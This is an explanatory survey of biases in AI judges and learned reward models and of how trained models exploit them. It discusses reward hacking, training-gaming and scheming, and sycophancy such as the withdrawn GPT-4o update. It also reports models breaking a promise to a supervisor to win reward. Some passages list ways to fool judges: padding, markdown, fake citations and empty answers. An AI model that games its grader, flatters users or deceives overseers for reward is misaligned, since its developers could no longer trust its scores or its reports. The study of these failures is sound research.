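# Biases of AI judges and learned reward models, and how trained models exploit them

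## How AI graders set rewards, and when a grading error matters

AI graders are machine-learning models that score the outputs of other models. Developers of language models use them because training requires far more scores than people can provide. Training makes a model more likely to write what scores well, so a grader's consistent mistake can become a habit of the model. Researchers have catalogued many such mistakes and measured their effects on training. A newer question is whether a model exploits its grader's mistakes more readily when the two share an origin.

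### The training loop

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of documents. At that stage, the model will continue a question with more text as readily as answer it. Developers then shape it with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, describes the basic loop. The model in training, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. A grader scores the answer. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats, often for thousands or millions of batches.

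Each adjustment to the policy is proportional to the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely, multiplied by a number representing how good the answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. The answer's true quality affects the adjustment only through this number.

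To discourage the policy from changing too much, most developers keep a frozen copy of it from before this stage and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's outputs drift from the copy's. They usually measure this drift with the KL divergence, in units called nats.

### Where the scores come from

People can supply the scores directly, by rating answers, choosing the better of two or pressing a thumbs-up button. For a loop of this length that is too slow, so developers usually collect a fixed set of human comparisons and fit a reward model to it. A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The fitting relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns the scores r of two answers into the probability that a rater picks the first:

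P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

An answer's chance of winning the comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores. A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Fitting minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the raters' choices. This raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, using whatever features of the text tell them apart. If raters happened to choose longer answers, length can become one of those features, even if the raters were choosing for accuracy.

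An AI judge needs no fitting, because the developer prompts a language model to do the rater's job. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. It instructs the model to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, explain its judgment briefly, and name a winner or a tie. It also instructs the model to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, so the prompt's writers evidently expected all three to bias the judge.

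Neither kind of grader is close to perfect. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 graders, mostly by having them pick the one good answer out of four. The top grader averaged 84.1 out of 100 across six domains. On precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, it scored 66.3%, while guessing would score 25%.

When a task has a checkable answer, developers often use a simpler grader called a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs code against tests. Much of the clearest evidence about grading errors comes from verifiers, because an experimenter can build one that is always correct and then add known kinds of errors.

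### Selection and group-normalized scores

The simplest way to use a grader is best-of-n selection, which means sampling n answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's parameters, although developers can then train on the selected answers. Even without any training, selection favors answers that the grader overrates. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a flaw that the grader mistakenly rewards with a very high score. A single sample will have the flaw 1% of the time, but a batch of 64 will include at least one flawed answer 47% of the time, and that answer will tend to be selected.

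Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second large model to estimate how well the policy should expect to do on a prompt. GRPO replaces that estimate with a comparison among siblings: it samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the original experiments), scores them all, and gives answer i the advantage

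Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

which is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. The advantage is the number that multiplies the gradient.

A grader that gives every answer two points too many does no harm, because subtracting the group mean removes the extra points. An error that favours some answers in a group over others remains, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify it. If a pass/fail grader fails 63 of 64 attempts at a hard question and passes one wrong answer, that answer receives an advantage of about 7.9, while each of the failures receives about −0.13. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

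### Random noise and systematic error

The damage a grading error does depends heavily on whether it follows a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, given the answer's true quality, it is independent of both the question and the answer. A systematic error does depend on them. For example, the grader may accept wrong answers that contain a certain word or come close to the right number.

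Random errors tend to average out. Suppose a pass/fail grader accepts a share a of wrong answers (its false-positive rate) and rejects a share b of correct ones, both at random. Correct answers then outscore wrong ones by 1 − a − b on average. If both shares are 30%, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, but correct answers still score higher, so the policy learns the right behavior more slowly. At a gap of zero there is nothing to learn, and below zero training makes the policy worse. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the scores on 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% with clean scores. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Under a fixed training budget, random noise can also lower final accuracy.

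Systematic errors behave differently because the policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues took a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, planted errors in it, and trained two small models against it. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", true accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the clean checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Instead of its usual working, the model had learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and to report that number as the answer.

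The researchers trace the difference to how often the trigger appears before training and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average on the gold label, the measure of true quality that the policy never sees. A common trigger leads to collapse if it tends to appear in bad answers, and to a plateau if it tends to appear in decent ones, because once every answer in a group passes, all the scores are equal and the advantages are zero. A rare trigger that tends to appear in bad answers usually fades before it can affect the outcome. The initial error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. In one comparison, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct value. Accepting errors on only one side let fewer wrong answers through at the start, but training ended worse, apparently because the policy learned to over- or underestimate.

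These errors were planted in a toy task, and the wider literature is narrow too. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Still, the distinction between random and systematic errors bears directly on AI judges. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that the errors of model-based graders are neither uniform nor independent, since they vary with the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt. Setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero, a common remedy for erratic judging, reduces only the random errors, while the systematic ones remain and become more repeatable.

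### Divergent episodes

For example, a user might ask whether 1900 was a leap year. One answer correctly states that it was not, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Another gives the same explanation but adds four paragraphs on the history of the calendar, one of which dates the Gregorian reform a century too late. An AI judge biased toward longer answers might give the short answer a 7 and the long one an 8.

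If a GRPO group contains only these two answers, their advantages are −1 and +1, and the update pushes the policy away from the better answer. Scores of 7.9 and 8 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. In a group of four with scores of 8, 7, 5 and 4, both answers have positive advantages, but the padded answer's is twice as large.

Suppose two policies face that question. An aligned policy does the task as its developers intend, so it gives the short answer. A training-gaming policy chooses outputs because it expects them to score well in training, whatever their merit, so it gives the padded answer if it expects this judge to overrate length. A divergent episode is a training episode in which the two policies would give different outputs. In every other episode they give the same output, so training cannot select between them.

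A grading error makes an episode divergent only if the training-gaming policy predicts the error. If it doesn't predict that the judge overrates length, it has no reason to pad, and both policies give the short answer. Random noise creates no divergent episodes because the policy can't predict it. A training-gaming policy may also predict an error that the grader does not make, in which case it diverges and loses reward. The number that matters is how many episodes contain a grading error whose direction the policy can predict.

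### Why honest policies can lose reward

The best-known argument that such episodes would be common is *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in 2022 by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks, with rewards that come mainly from human judgments. The evaluators have predictable false beliefs and biases, and Alex has learned a good deal about them from reading much of what people have written and from being rated during training. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades. Wherever Alex can detect that the evaluators are wrong, it gets more reward for telling them what they believe than for telling the truth. For example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have received more reward if it didn't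 mention heliocentrism.

Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". Honesty can at best earn the same reward as this strategy, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more reward. A few such situations are enough for honesty to earn less.

Cotra considers several possible fixes in the essay's *Appendices*. The developers could hire better-informed evaluators, which would remove some blind spots, but Alex could still exploit the errors that even the best available panel makes. They could also use evaluators with very different views, in the hope that their biases cancel. Cotra grants that this would help somewhat, because a model that can't predict who will grade it has a harder time tailoring its answers to the grader's biases. In the terms used above, diversity turns some systematic error into noise. It doesn't remove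 weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, and Cotra's example is susceptibility to flattery.

Another reply is that honesty might win despite earning slightly less, because it may be a simpler or more natural strategy for training to find. Cotra finds this unpersuasive because it relies on training being suboptimal in just the way that would suit us. This is the weaker half of Cotra's case. The experiments with planted errors support the claim that training rewards models for exploiting predictable grading errors, but they don't show that a policy rewarded for exploiting many such errors starts looking for them in general. For example, the model that learned to write fake Python had learned only one bad habit on one kind of sum.

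### Trial and error, and the question of shared origins

That model also shows that reward hacking, a rise in score that comes from the grader's errors and not from better work, can happen without any intention to game the grader. Some early answers happened to contain the trigger and scored well, so the updates made such answers more common. A larger case followed the same pattern in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that agreed with users to an absurd degree, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert's *Lecture 9* recounts that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which outweighed its main rewards. That account doesn't require the model to have understood how it was being scored, so a hacked grader is weak evidence of a training-gaming policy.

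Through trial and error, a policy learns to exploit only the grading mistakes it encounters often enough for the updates to reinforce. A policy that can predict its grader could aim at a rare mistake on the first attempt. Cotra's Alex predicts human graders from long exposure to human writing. When the grader is a language model, the policy may have another source of insight, because the two often descend from the same model. Lambert notes that developers usually build the reward model from the same instruction-tuned model that becomes the policy. In *DeepSeekMath*, both descended from one 7-billion-parameter base model. Malik and colleagues found that a policy's performance can drop significantly when its reward model comes from a different lineage, which gives developers a practical reason to use related models. It is an open question whether a policy can foresee the blind spots of a related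 model better than it could foresee a human's.

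## Why a common origin could raise or lower the number of divergent episodes

Models trained from the same base model learned from the same text and tend to share habits. If one of them grades the other, their common origin could make the grader easier to exploit in at least three ways. It could also make exploitation rarer, because a policy that shares its grader's false beliefs can't take advantage of them.

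### How a related grader could be easier to exploit

A grader may miss the mistakes that the policy tends to make. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in models that grade their own work. It uses the term "correlated priors" to mean that the answers a model produces most easily may also be the ones it is most overconfident about when it grades. Such a grader could do well on a standard test set and still do badly on the outputs it has to score in training.

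When the policy and grader are the same network, training updates both at once, so the policy's score can rise because the grader has become more lenient. When Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B this way without safeguards, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. A frozen grader can't become more lenient during training, even if it began as an exact copy of the policy, but its priors can still be correlated with the policy's.

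A policy may also be able to predict a related grader by using its own judgment. If the grader is a near-copy of the policy, the policy may only need to work out how it would score the answer itself, whereas predicting a human rater requires an accurate picture of human raters, including what they get wrong. The forum post *a problem and three ideas* considers models that learn to predict both how a human will answer a question and what the real answer is, and argues that the two tasks share almost all of their computation. The overlap should be even larger if the grader and the policy have a common ancestor.

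Finally, a grader may favour text that is familiar to it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges can recognize outputs from related models and prefer them even when human raters find the quality equal. GRPO cancels any bonus that all the answers in a group receive, so this bias affects the updates only if some of the answers are more familiar than others. For example, a user might ask for one plain paragraph, and the grader might give a higher score to an answer with the headings and bullet points that it and the policy usually produce. An aligned policy would then lose reward for writing the plain paragraph.

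### When both models believe the same falsehood

Suppose the policy and its judge both learned from their pretraining data the false belief that 1900 was a leap year. When a user asks whether it was, an aligned policy says yes because it is trying to be accurate and believes this is true. A training-gaming policy also says yes, because it expects the judge to agree. The judge marks both answers correct. Training has reinforced a false answer, but the episode wasn't divergent and gave gaming no advantage over honesty.

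The two policies diverge only if the trained model can determine that 1900 was not a leap year and can also predict that the judge will grade as if it was. A common origin makes the judge's errors easier for the model to predict, but it also makes the model less likely to recognize them as errors.

Some developers choose a grader related to the policy partly so that the two share the same knowledge. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model for this reason. The two models' knowledge matches less closely if developers keep training the policy but not the grader.

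A grader's mistake doesn't always come from a false belief, however. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models judge answers to grade-school mathematics problems without a reference solution. A judge that was shown an answer and told to recompute the result still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the same model had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown, it accepted 1.2%. The model got about 7% of these problems wrong when it solved them itself, so its false-positive rate could not have exceeded about 7% if its own answers had been independent of the ones it was shown. Most of the bad verdicts therefore came from the influence of the shown answer, even though the judge was capable of finding the right one.

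Two copies of one model can thus have different information during an episode. A policy that reasons at length before answering could have better information about the correct answer than an identical judge that reads only the finished answer. The policy in Zhou's main experiment had no such advantage, because it had to answer without showing its reasoning and was right on only about 20% of the problems.

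If a pass/fail judge would accept both the right answer and a wrong one, a policy that has found the right answer may gain nothing by giving the wrong one. The incentive to exploit the judge's errors is stronger when the policy can't solve the problem and can detect that it can't. The honest response is then to admit this, but a plausible guess may score higher.

### What a training-gaming policy has to know

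A model could want a high score without being able to foresee its grader's mistakes. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) develops Cotra's idea of playing the training game. He defines a training-gamer as a model that understands how it is trained and explicitly aims at some part of the process that assigns its reward. He compares it to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. Such a model may value the score for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as gaining power later.

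Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean training-gaming in order to gain power. His requirements include knowing at least roughly what training will reward, but a model plausibly doesn't need precise details of the reward process to begin scheming. A model with only a rough idea would usually do the task well, because good work would be its best guess at what scores well. It would have a training-gamer's motive but very few divergent episodes.

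Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) later tested how far a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

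This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes about its grader. It doesn't show that models form accurate beliefs, since the researchers planted false ones. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker (their term for a model that acts on such beliefs) can be mistaken about what graders reward, though they expect continued training to reduce these mistakes.

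A policy can also win divergent episodes without any beliefs about a grader, if it has a narrow motive such as a liking for long answers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists collections of such motives among the outcomes that could earn the highest reward. It also gives a reason why training might favour a single broad motive: a pattern of thought that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more contexts. If that is right, the variety of exploitable errors matters as well as their number. A thousand episodes that all reward padding may teach a policy only to pad. A policy that looks for errors would have more of an edge if those episodes contained a thousand different ones.

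### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the opposing effects combine:

rate of divergent episodes = e × k × p

An episode has an exploitable error if the grader would score a worse output above a better one and the policy could write either. The share of episodes with such an error is e. Of those episodes, k is the share in which the policy knows which output is better. When it does know, p is the chance that it predicts the grader's error. The inputs below are invented.

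| Grader | e | k | p | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.0% |
| Identical model | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.4% |
| Older, weaker relative | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14.4% |

The policy can predict the identical model and the older relative with equal ease. It shares most of the identical model's false beliefs, but by assumption it no longer makes many of the older model's mistakes. On these numbers, a developer would do better to grade with a current copy of the policy than with last year's model.

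Small changes to the inputs would reorder the table. The identical model matches the human if k is 0.44 instead of 0.3, or if e is about 0.30, which correlated priors could cause. The value of p for human graders is especially doubtful. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI study of strong models trained on labels from weaker ones, anticipates that superhuman models will be very good at imitating human supervisors. If p were 0.9 for humans too, their rate would also be 14.4%, and a common origin could only help.

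Some indirect evidence supports the worry about weak relatives. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within a model family, policies learned to exploit weaker judges faster. It also cites another experiment in which weakening a judge that was already weaker than the policy had the same effect. But a weaker judge presumably makes more errors, so a higher e could explain these results without any change in k or p. The paper's only judge that was smaller than its policy can't settle the question, because it came from a different family and solved problems about as well as the policy did.

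The formula also omits divergent episodes in which a training-gaming policy expects an error that the grader doesn't make. Honesty scores better in these episodes. A policy that gained from 8% of its episodes and made this mistake in another 10% would lose reward more often than it gained. A common origin might therefore help a training-gaming policy both to predict more of the grader's real errors and to avoid expecting errors that the grader doesn't make.

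How much a rate of 5% or 14% would matter depends partly on what Carlsmith calls slack, the room that training leaves for a model that earns less than the maximum reward. With a lot of slack, an honest policy could persist through training despite many losses. Carlsmith tentatively prefers less slack, because it gives developers more confidence about what kind of model they will get.

### Padding and other errors of style

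The identical model does well in the table only because k is low, and shared beliefs keep k low only for errors of fact or reasoning. A policy can detect padding without special knowledge. In the leap-year example, it can detect that the user didn't ask for four paragraphs of calendar history. The same model may still give the longer answer a higher score when it acts as the judge, because a bias in scoring need not correspond to any belief the model has when it writes. For such errors, k is close to 1 even if the grader is an exact copy of the policy.

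If every exploitable error were stylistic, with k at 1, the identical model's rate would be 18% and the human's 10%. With a mixture of errors and the table's other inputs unchanged, the identical model becomes a worse grader than the human once style accounts for more than about a quarter of the exploitable errors. The case for grading a model with its own copy therefore depends heavily on the kinds of errors the copy makes.

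The policy's idea of what users want might have the same bias as the judge's scores. An aligned policy would then pad its answers because it expects users to prefer longer ones, and the episode wouldn't be divergent. Some biases are also so common that a policy could predict them in any grader. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* warns that all the judges on a panel may respond to the same spurious feature. If nearly every judge overrates length, a policy can learn this, and p will be high even when the policy and judge are unrelated. A common origin would affect p most for biases peculiar to one model family.

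### What each quantity needs as evidence

Measuring e requires a gold label hidden from both the policy and the grader. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the policy answers 100 test problems twice after every ten training steps, and the researchers count the outputs of each type that the judge accepts but that are wrong by the gold label. They measure the increase since the start of training so that the judge's initial errors don't count as hacking.

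Zhou's figures allow a similar calculation. Before training, about 79% of the policy's answers were wrong and the judge accepted 65% of those, so just over half of all outputs were accepted errors. This probably overstates e, because the judge also accepted 96% of the correct answers, so a policy that could produce the correct answer would have gained little by giving a different one. The count can also miss errors, because it includes only outputs the policy already produces, and a training-gaming policy might write something it would never otherwise write.

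Evidence about k has to come from the episodes in which the grader is wrong, so overall accuracy isn't enough. Two models that are each right 80% of the time could fail on the same fifth of the questions, in which case the policy is never right when the grader is wrong, or on entirely different questions, in which case it always is. The policy should also have as much room to reason as in training, given how much Zhou's judge improved when it had to commit to an answer first. For errors of style, researchers could ask the policy which of two answers better fits the user's request, without mentioning a grader.

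A test to estimate p would have to check whether the policy can predict the grader's verdicts on outputs that the grader misjudges, and it would have to count false alarms. It would also need an unrelated grader of similar accuracy for comparison, since any capable model might predict a common bias. Signs that a model has its grader in mind are weaker evidence, because a model can be aware of its grader and still be wrong about what the grader will reward. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), cites a monitor of internal activations that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8, which detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

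## What tests with fixed answers show about length, position and style

How easily a policy can exploit a judge depends partly on how strongly the judge responds to padding and other features of style. Researchers have mostly measured this response without training a policy. They take a fixed set of answers, change one feature that shouldn't affect quality, and count how often the judge's verdict changes.

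### How the tests work

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CALM, a set of such tests covering 12 biases. A judge first compares two answers. A language model then rewrites one of them, for example by lengthening it without adding information or by inserting a fake book citation, and the judge compares the pair again. For some biases, the researchers instead add a sentence to the judge's instructions, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

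Judges are partly random, so some verdicts would change anyway. To measure this, Ye and colleagues also repeated comparisons unchanged. ChatGPT gave the same verdict in 90.6% of these repeats, but in only 56.6% of cases when the two answers swapped places. The 34-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of order than the robustness rate alone.

This correction can be large for an erratic judge. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, reran nine of the CALM tests on six newer judges. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same 438 pairs a second time, it changed its verdict on 116 of them. A swap test on this judge would therefore show many changed verdicts even if order had no effect.

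A robustness rate also doesn't measure whether the original verdict was right. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a bias, a response to something irrelevant to the task, from an ordinary judging error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it missed the mistake has made an ordinary error. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, measures bias only on comparisons that the judge got right before the edit. It also uses a strong model to discard edits that changed which answer was better.

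### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for it by swapping the two answers and found that most judges of the time favored the first. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) separates position consistency, which is how often a judge picks the same answer after a swap, from preference fairness, which is how far its choices favor one position. A judge whose choices change after a swap when the answers are close in quality can have poor consistency without favoring either position.

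Position bias is too regular to be chance. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) established this with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations of answers from about 40 models. The bias varied a lot between judges and between tasks. The gap in quality between the answers affected it strongly, while the length of the text in the prompt had little effect.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026), the largest recent audit, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. It measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the win rate of the answer shown first. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only other judge above 0.10, at 0.125.

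Both of these biased judges were also extremely repeatable, with retest reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A developer who checked them only by rerunning the same comparisons would have found almost nothing wrong. MiniMax M2.7, by contrast, changed its verdict on 18% of pairs after a swap, but its overall lean was only 0.020. Its retest reliability was the lowest in the group, so many of those changes were probably noise.

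Newer judges don't always have less position bias. GPT-5.4 had a position bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports less bias in GPT-4.1-mini than in the older GPT-4o-mini. The first answer won on 17 of 29 questions with GPT-4.1-mini and on 21 of 29 with GPT-4o-mini. But a difference of four questions is weak evidence, and Norman and colleagues found almost no difference between the same two models.

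Difficulty seems to matter more. Norman and colleagues compared MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, with JudgeBench, a harder test where one answer is objectively correct. The median share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 8% to 25%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, it fell to about 2%. Together with the finding about quality gaps, this suggests that order mostly affects a judge's verdict when the judge can't identify the better answer.

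### Length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favor longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. It affects both learned reward models and AI judges. In an early test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* padded 23 answers with repetitive lists. All the judges were vulnerable to some degree, though GPT-4 was much less so than the others. Results were more mixed by 2024, when the six judges in CALM kept between 88% and 98% of their verdicts after one answer was made longer, and some were biased against very long answers.

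The June 2026 audit seems to show that length bias has almost disappeared. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. A correlation that small accounts for about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts.

However, this test doesn't hold quality fixed, because the answers came from different models and differed in many ways besides length. If the longer answers were better, an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation, and a judge with a correlation near zero could be biased against length. Norman and colleagues caution against generalizing beyond their single set of judging instructions and their way of measuring length.

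Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different study from the one by Shi and colleagues), ran a controlled test of five judges on 50 questions. Each question had a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that was meant to add no new facts, so the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no bias. All five judges also appear in the June audit.

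| Judge | Correlation with length, natural answers | Score for longer answer, controlled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The two measures don't rank the judges similarly. Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest correlation of the five but is the only one with a clear preference for the shorter answer. The controlled test is more relevant to what a policy could gain by padding, because it changes answers in the way padding would. But the test is small, and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all the expansions.

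Soumik also tested whether the judges could recognize useful length. Each of 25 further pairs contained a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models could therefore recognize completeness, but they also rewarded filler.

Other 2026 results suggest that length bias persists in some judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found them more vulnerable to wordier versions of an answer than to a change of order. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used math problems to test three judges for length bias. Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b picked the correct answer about 95% of the time, but Gemma 4 26B only 76%.

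### Formatting, tone and citations

Soumik found a stronger and more uniform bias toward formatting. Each judge compared a markdown version of a text (with headings, bullet points and bold type) with a plain prose version of the same content, in both orders. On the same kind of scale as before, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only GPT-4o was close to neutral, at +0.10.

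Some of the preference for markdown may reflect a real benefit to readers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for math questions, where structure can help, but their scores for creative writing were only +0.25 and 0. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so their 57% is a rough guide at best.

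These pairs had the same content, so judges didn't have to weigh formatting against correctness. Yin and colleagues gave judges a harder choice between a correct answer and a wrong one with a more attractive style. In the formatting test, the wrong answer had equations and step headings while the correct one was plain text. In the tone test, the wrong answer was assertive and the correct one hedged. In the authority test, the wrong answer cited invented research and institutions. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the correct answer.

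| Style of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Confident tone | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Fake citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Formatting can sway judges when two answers are equally good, but it seldom outweighs a clear mistake. Fake citations had a much larger effect, and lowered Gemma's accuracy to about chance. The exact size of the effect is uncertain without the judges' accuracy on the same pairs before the edits. But the tests of tone and citations both used questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference between their results.

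A warning about authority bias in the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%. Asking the model to review its verdicts afterwards worked less well, correcting only 28 of its 106 mistakes. In a typical failure, the model recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its original verdict was unbiased. Like the Qwen3 judge that accepted wrong answers to math problems, Claude could find the flaw, and a policy trained from Claude might be able to find it too.

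Citations don't always help an answer, however. In tests by Casu and colleagues, fake citations and emotional rewriting changed more verdicts than any other cue, with average robustness rates of 0.71 and 0.72. When a fake citation changed a verdict, the judge moved away from the answer containing it 89% of the time. When emotional rewriting changed a verdict, the judge moved away from the rewritten answer 97% of the time, which agrees with an earlier finding by Ye and colleagues that judges tend to prefer unemotional answers.

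Gemma 4 26B was a judge in both of the 2026 studies, so a difference between models can't fully explain their conflicting results on citations. The results may differ because Yin and colleagues worked scholarly language into answers to factual questions, whereas the CALM prompts include coding and role-play, where a book reference may look out of place. The 89% also depends on which answers carried the citations, because a verdict can move away from an answer only if the judge originally chose it. A policy that added citations for every judge could lose reward on some prompts.

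There is less evidence about self-praise, meaning claims within an answer that it is accurate or carefully checked. The closest CALM test compares the scores judges give a revised answer with and without its revision history. Average scores changed only slightly, by less than 0.3 points, rising for four judges and falling for two. This is indirect evidence, because showing a judge the revision history is different from including self-praise in the answer.

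*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some judges, including leading commercial models of the time, accepted answers with no content as correct.

### Why the audits disagree

The studies disagree partly because they gave judges different answers to compare. Soumik found position bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.125 in the June audit. But Soumik's test showed each judge two identical answers, and a judge that notices this can call a tie. On real pairs from MT-Bench, order clearly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Soumik counted every verdict that changed after the answers were swapped as a tie, the share of ties rose from 4% to 13%.

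The effect of position also varies with the source of real answers. Swapping the order of the two answers changed Claude Opus 4.6's verdict on about 4% of MT-Bench pairs in the June audit, and on about 13% of the pairs that Yin and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

The instructions to the judge can reverse a bias. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's score for longer answers went from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. The same instruction reduced Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. Adding it to reduce one bias may therefore strengthen another. The June audit used a single set of instructions and mostly switched off the judges' built-in reasoning, so its results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

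In most of these tests, the judge chooses between two answers, while a judge in GRPO training may score each answer alone. *FairJudge* (2026) cites evidence that the two formats can produce contradictory judgments of the same content. Scoring each answer alone removes errors caused by the order of the candidates, but it leaves the judge with nothing to compare the answer with.

How an audit reads a judge's verdict can distort its measurement of position bias. To save computation, some audits take the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token instead of letting it write a reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this overstated position bias in every condition they tested. Their three Qwen3 judges didn't begin their replies with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and first-token readings of those pairs mostly picked whichever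 answer came first. Across all the judges in the study, first-token verdicts on such pairs changed 90% of the time when the answers were swapped, compared with 48% for written replies. Measured accuracy hardly changed, so an accuracy check would probably not have exposed the problem.

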